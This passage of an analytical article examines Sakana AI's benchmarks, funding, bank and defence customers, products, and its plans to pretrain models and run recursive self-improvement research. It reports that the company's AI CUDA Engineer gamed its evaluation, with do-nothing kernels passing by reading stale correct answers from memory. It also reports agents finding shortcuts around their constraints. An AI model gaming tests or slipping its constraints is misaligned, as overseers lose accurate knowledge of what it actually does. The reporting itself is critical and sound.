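There are at least two possible reasons. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. New exam questions are harder to prepare for. The exams also require knowledge of Japanese rules and products, which, as with Namazu Small, the company can't easily add by adapting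 other people's models. A model pretrained on more Japanese material would do better, which is one argument for the company's plan to pretrain its own.

### The speed claims of February 2025

Most of the figures supporting these methods come from Sakana AI, and one of its best-known results turned out to be wrong. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models.

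Some of the kernels were bogus. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of them and that the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains several ways a kernel can do this. For example, a kernel that does nothing can pass if the test program reads its output from memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. It also looks extremely fast because it does no work. The Stanford researchers repeatedly saw such tricks in AI-written kernels, so Sakana AI was not the only lab with the problem, but it published the speeds before it had found the flaw.

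Sakana AI apologised in a statement that Hackster added to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It said it had closed many of the loopholes, and it promised to revise the paper. Later in 2025 it published a follow-up with a more robust benchmark.

The episode is relevant to Sakana AI's other work because evolutionary search is good at finding mistakes in a test. A program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the highest scorers will also keep any that score well for the wrong reason. Akiba and colleagues used separate problems for the search and the final test, which stops a model from scoring well on the final test just by fitting the search problems. It doesn't help if the scoring program has a flaw.

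Fugu is easier to check than most research systems because anyone in a country where Sakana AI sells it can pay to use it. An outside group could run Fugu and the single models on the same tests with the same tools and record the cost of each task.

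## What investors, customers and products show

By April 2026 investors had put $412 million into Sakana AI. That money reflects what they expect the company to become. Repeat purchases would be better evidence for Ito's strategy, because a customer who buys again has presumably found the work useful.

### Investors in a deliberate order

According to the METI minutes, Ito told the subcommittee that the founders had thought hard about how to combine foreign and Japanese investors. He said they started in Silicon Valley with Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. He didn't want people to value the technology only for its use in Japanese, and he thought only Silicon Valley investors could give it a global price.

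Ito planned to do business in Japan, so he wanted to approach Japanese investors next, but he decided to get one more foreign endorsement first. Nvidia provided it by investing a large sum at a valuation of more than $1 billion, which made Sakana AI a unicorn. Ito then brought in Japanese companies that he thought Sakana AI could work with: the country's three largest banks and one leading company each from life insurance, non-life insurance, aviation, trading and IT services. Taniguchi told the same hearing that two life insurers, Nippon Life and Meiji Yasuda, had invested two days earlier, so Sakana AI was no longer limited to one company per industry.

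Another founder at the hearing, Ogata of the battery company TeraWatt Technology, said that when Khosla Ventures evaluated him, Vinod Khosla told him not to mention his business model and gave him 40 minutes to talk about technology. The firm decided within two or three weeks. If the firm judged Sakana AI the same way, its investment is strong evidence of the founders' technical reputation but almost no evidence of demand. Nvidia's endorsement is harder to interpret, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and gains from a growing market whichever approach wins, including one that aims to use fewer chips.

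Ogata also said that the first investors influence who follows. Ito chose the order of his investors for this reason. The banks could see that Khosla and Nvidia had already agreed to invest, so outsiders shouldn't count each investor's decision as an independent judgement.

Sakana AI raised its latest round, the Series B, in stages. In November 2025 it raised ¥20 billion ($135 million) at a valuation of about $2.635 billion, according to Sacra's company profile *Sakana AI*. Sakana AI said that by April 2026 the round had grown to ¥32 billion ($200 million) and the valuation to ¥432 billion ($2.7 billion). MUFG, Japan's largest banking group, and Khosla Ventures invested again. Google, Citi, Mitsubishi Electric, Salesforce's venture arm and In-Q-Tel, a strategic investor for the US government, also took part. Investment from Google and In-Q-Tel is a little awkward for a company that offers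 Japan more independence from American AI, though Sakana AI didn't publish the size of their stakes.

Both valuations include the new money. Subtracting it gives

2.635 − 0.135 = 2.5 and 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5

in billions of dollars, so the later investors paid the same price as the earlier ones. The company's price in dollars did not rise in those five months.

Sakana AI's $2.7 billion valuation applies the price investors paid for about 7% of the company to all the other shares. Even at a generous 20 times annual revenue, Sakana AI would need to take in $135 million a year to be worth that much. In its funding announcement, it described its work for large companies as "healthy and growing" but gave no revenue figure.

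A stock market listing would settle the question, because Sakana AI would have to publish its sales and losses. On November 10, 2026, Nippon.com reported in *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* that the company might list its shares. Wang (2026), in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？* for the Chinese news site Guancha, summarised press reports that it had hired Goldman Sachs as an adviser and might be worth more than Ito's former employer Mercari, then valued at about ¥680 billion. A METI official told the 2025 hearing that Japanese start-ups are typically worth about ¥10 billion when they list, so a listing at that value would be exceptional.

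Sakana AI replied that it had no plans to list in the near future. Ha told TechCrunch that the reported date and valuation were speculative but that he expected the company to list in Japan eventually (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*).

### Banks, then ministries

At a hearing in February 2025, Taniguchi said Sakana AI's business had not yet begun. In his recorded testimony there, Ito said the company was already working with banks and insurers. The two statements are consistent if that work was still at the trial stage.

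Later that year Sakana AI announced partnerships with MUFG and with Daiwa Securities, a brokerage, to develop AI for their particular needs. One project with MUFG is a lending system. When a company asks for a loan, bank staff normally read its accounts, compare it with others in its industry, estimate whether it can repay from its earnings, and write a case for senior colleagues to approve or reject.

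In the funding announcement, Sakana AI called experienced staff's unwritten knowledge the main gap between general models and professional work. A general model can summarise accounts, but it can't explain why a particular bank lends to one supplier and turns down another with similar figures, because the bank's staff rarely write their reasons down. To close this gap, Sakana AI assigns engineers who can build models themselves to one narrow field, where they redesign the work around AI.

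Such a system is hard to test properly. A bank can find out within weeks whether the drafts save time, but a loan may take years to go bad. The bank can run the system on old applications instead, but it can't know whether the companies it rejected would have repaid. Sakana AI wrote that it had started developing AI for its finance partners in 2025, but the announcement doesn't include test results, savings or the number of staff who use the system. MUFG's decision to invest again suggests that it was satisfied with the early work, or at least still hopeful.

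Sakana AI says it has also built an application with SMBC Group, another of the three big banks, that uses several AI agents to write proposals. It developed CoffeeBench with the audit firm KPMG AZSA, a test in which agents run businesses in a simulated coffee supply chain over a long period. The newest models differed widely in how well their businesses did. This is useful evidence for a company that sells help choosing between models, although a simulation is much simpler than a real supply chain.

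MUFG and SMBC are both shareholders in Sakana AI and customers. Ito planned it that way, and it gave a young company access to banks that might otherwise have ignored it. But owning a stake gives a bank an extra reason to send Sakana AI work. Contracts from companies that own no shares would be more convincing, as would a shareholder's decision to extend a system to thousands of staff.

Government work followed:

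- In June 2025 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications selected Sakana AI for a project on countering false information online.
- For the defence ministry's procurement agency, the company is studying how a combination of AI technologies could speed up observation, reporting and the allocation of resources.
- In July 2026 it signed a research contract with the defence ministry itself, on using AI to analyse and combine information from many sources, according to Faisal.

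On November 27, 2026, Sakana AI set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, with Ito as chief executive. Sakana AI described defence and intelligence as one of its core businesses and said the new company would provide the security needed to handle highly classified information.

Ito had asked the government to be a first user, and it has partly done so, but ministries have so far paid mostly for research and demonstrations. Regular use, the next step in Ito's plan, is a bigger commitment. Japan also plans to choose domestic models for its Self-Defense Forces' systems, and Sakana AI's is a candidate, according to Japanese media reports that Wang cited. Since Ito advises the prime minister's government on AI while running a company that sells to its defence ministry, it would help if officials published their reasons for choosing a supplier.

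### From projects to products

Work for one client at a time grows slowly, because each new client needs more engineers. In July 2025, Sota Omura, now head of product development, joined the team that did this work. He told Sakana AI that he soon began meeting younger colleagues to discuss whether a product could bring the same technology to many customers at once.

Around then Ito asked Omura how to treat model development as part of the company's own business. Models cost money to develop, and a product is one way to earn it back. Omura proposed a product business that included model development, and the effort became a partly independent branch of the client team. It separated fully once the company had decided to release Sakana Chat, and Omura has led it since February 2026. He credited Ha with the pace that followed, since Ha had made clear that this would be the year Sakana AI shipped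 products.

| Product | Launch in 2026 | What it does | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana Chat | March | Answers questions and drafts text | Namazu, Sakana AI's adapted open-weight model |
| Sakana Marlin | June | Researches a business question and writes a report with slides | Several models, which it has work on a problem for a long time |
| Sakana Fugu | June | Divides tasks among models, mainly for software developers | Mostly other companies' models |
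| Sakana Translate | After Fugu | Translates text | Namazu |

The product team has only about fifteen people, so its four launches show that Sakana AI can build quickly. However, Omura gave no sales or user numbers, and some of the products are not meant to earn money yet. Sakana Chat is free, and so is the mobile app the company released on December 2, with paid plans to follow. Sakana AI called Marlin its first commercial product.

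Sakana AI says that after a November 2026 update, Marlin's most thorough mode uses about seven times as many sources as the original version and writes reports about five times as long. The company acknowledged that thinking longer is different from thinking better. The quality of business research is hard to measure because there is often no single right answer. Customers will have to judge whether Marlin's advice helps them, and the share who renew would be a more informative measure than the number of sources.

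Sakana AI's sales team started in earnest only in September 2026. Its head, Hidekazu Kakishima, previously sold cloud services and drones. He explained in the company's *Taking Japan-Born AI Products to the World* (2026) that it relies on partners because its resources are limited. It encourages IT service companies to build its products into their own systems, and it sells through other technology companies' online marketplaces.

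Kakishima is also hiring engineers to work at customers' sites and apply what they learn to the product. He hopes more customers will eventually manage without them. Until then, part of the product business will need extra staff for each new customer, like the client work it was supposed to improve on.

He said that many customers had made inquiries, and that politics had helped. In February 2026 the US government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk. Kakishima thinks this made businesses wary of depending on one model. That is a good reason to want a product like Fugu, even if Fugu depends on American suppliers too. But an inquiry doesn't commit a customer to buy, and he didn't say how many led to sales.

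The company is also trying to reach foreign customers. In December 2026 it began offering start-ups backed by the investment firm Antler up to $1,500 each in credits for Fugu Max and Namazu. The offer excludes companies operating in the EU, Britain and Switzerland because of data-protection rules. The app is available in eight countries and territories, including the United States.

### From adapting models to pretraining one

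Until recently, Sakana AI planned to create its own models by adapting other developers' models. Its Namazu series uses several of these as starting points. According to Wang, one version is based on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Wang thought this fit poorly with Sakana AI's role as a national champion. Faisal named Meta and DeepSeek as sources of the original models. Namazu Small is based on an Nvidia model, and Sakana AI plans to let customers run it on their own machines.

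Adaptation produced uneven results in Namazu Small. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 73.5, against 29.3 for Nvidia's own finished model of the same size. On HealthBench, a test of answers about health, it scored 40.6, against 47.5 for Nvidia's model, according to Sakana AI.

Akiba's announcement of Sawara on October 26, 2026, was therefore a real change. The company wants control over the training data and methods, according to EconoTimes. Ha told TechCrunch that Sakana AI lacked only pretraining to become "a full-stack company", meaning one that does every stage of the work itself. Faisal reported that training would begin in November, a month earlier than EconoTimes reported.

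### AI that improves AI

Akiba's talk at the symposium was about language model development at the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which Sakana AI had opened in June 2026. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next version. The company plans to pretrain models to work as agents, have those agents do AI research, and use their findings to train better models. Agents will help plan the experiments for Sawara, the company's model pretraining project, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026).

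The Decoder's article about the lab, *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself...*, presented its work as a possible way out of the spending race. Sakana AI believes that AI can improve itself with modest computing power, on a budget that a country like Japan can afford. The lab pointed to ShinkaEvolve, which improves programs and needed only 150 attempts on some difficult problems, and to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained 30 percentage points on a software engineering test, more than doubling its score.

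These are good results, but the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the program around a language model, not the model's weights. Developers can test such a change by running the program on some tasks, but to test a new pretraining method they have to train a model. A method that helps a small model may also not help a large one, so developers with more computing power have an advantage in pretraining research.

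Self-improvement also magnifies differences between competitors. Suppose each round makes Sakana AI's research 10% faster and a richer rival's 20% faster. After ten rounds, Sakana AI would work about 2.6 times as fast as at the start (1.1¹⁰) and the rival about 6.2 times as fast (1.2¹⁰). Sakana AI would need to be considerably better at choosing experiments to make up for running fewer.

Having an AI system help design its successor also creates a safety problem, because a flaw in one version can carry over to the next and the system may make changes faster than people can check them. It may also learn to pass tests without doing what their designers wanted. Sakana AI has seen this happen, and in the lab's founding statement it listed changes that passed benchmarks but failed in actual use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. The bogus CUDA kernels of 2025 were a harmless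 example of the same problem.

The company promised to publish negative results and build in safeguards that others can verify. It didn't explain what the safeguards would be, who would check them or what would make it stop an experiment. If modest computing power is enough, as it claims, oversight would become harder, because governments can find a few enormous data centres more easily than many ordinary ones.

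### Why the company changed course

One explanation is that the original bet fell short. Ha once told AFP that a new company's chance of succeeding by building a gigantic model was "actually quite low, especially in Japan", according to The Standard. In its April 2026 funding announcement, Sakana AI still compared training another large model from scratch to reinventing the wheel, and argued that Japan should focus on post-training. Akiba announced Sawara about six months later.

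Ha's explanation is that the economics changed. *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (Yang, 2026) reports that he told CNBC that the company had deliberately avoided spending on large foundation models when it started, and that training from scratch was now becoming feasible.

He is probably right that it has become cheaper to reach a given level of quality. Suppose the cost falls to a third each year. A model that cost $100 million three years ago would then cost about $3.7 million today (100 ÷ 3³), but it would be only as good as a model from three years ago. Cheaper training explains how Sakana AI can afford to pretrain a model, but not why customers would choose it over a newer open-weight model they can download for free.

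Ha gave TechCrunch a better reason. He said that open-weight models tend to be biased towards their creators and may refuse questions about Japanese politics. Government agencies also want to audit the training data, customise the model and run it in their own buildings. An adapted open-weight model can meet the last two demands, but agencies can audit the training data only if the original developer has released all of it, which most don't do.

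Sakana AI's original bet on adapting and combining other people's models gave it products to sell, but not everything that a defence ministry wants to buy. Lower costs then made it possible to fill that gap. Ha doesn't expect a domestic model to end Japan's reliance on foreign AI, and the company still isn't trying to match the largest models.

Sakana AI has not disclosed Sawara's size, design or test scores. When Sawara Small comes out, the most useful comparison will be with Namazu Small, especially on questions about Japan that a model has to answer from memory. If Sawara does no better, its customers will be paying mainly to know where their model came from. Some ministries may think that is worth the money, but banks will probably want a better model as well.
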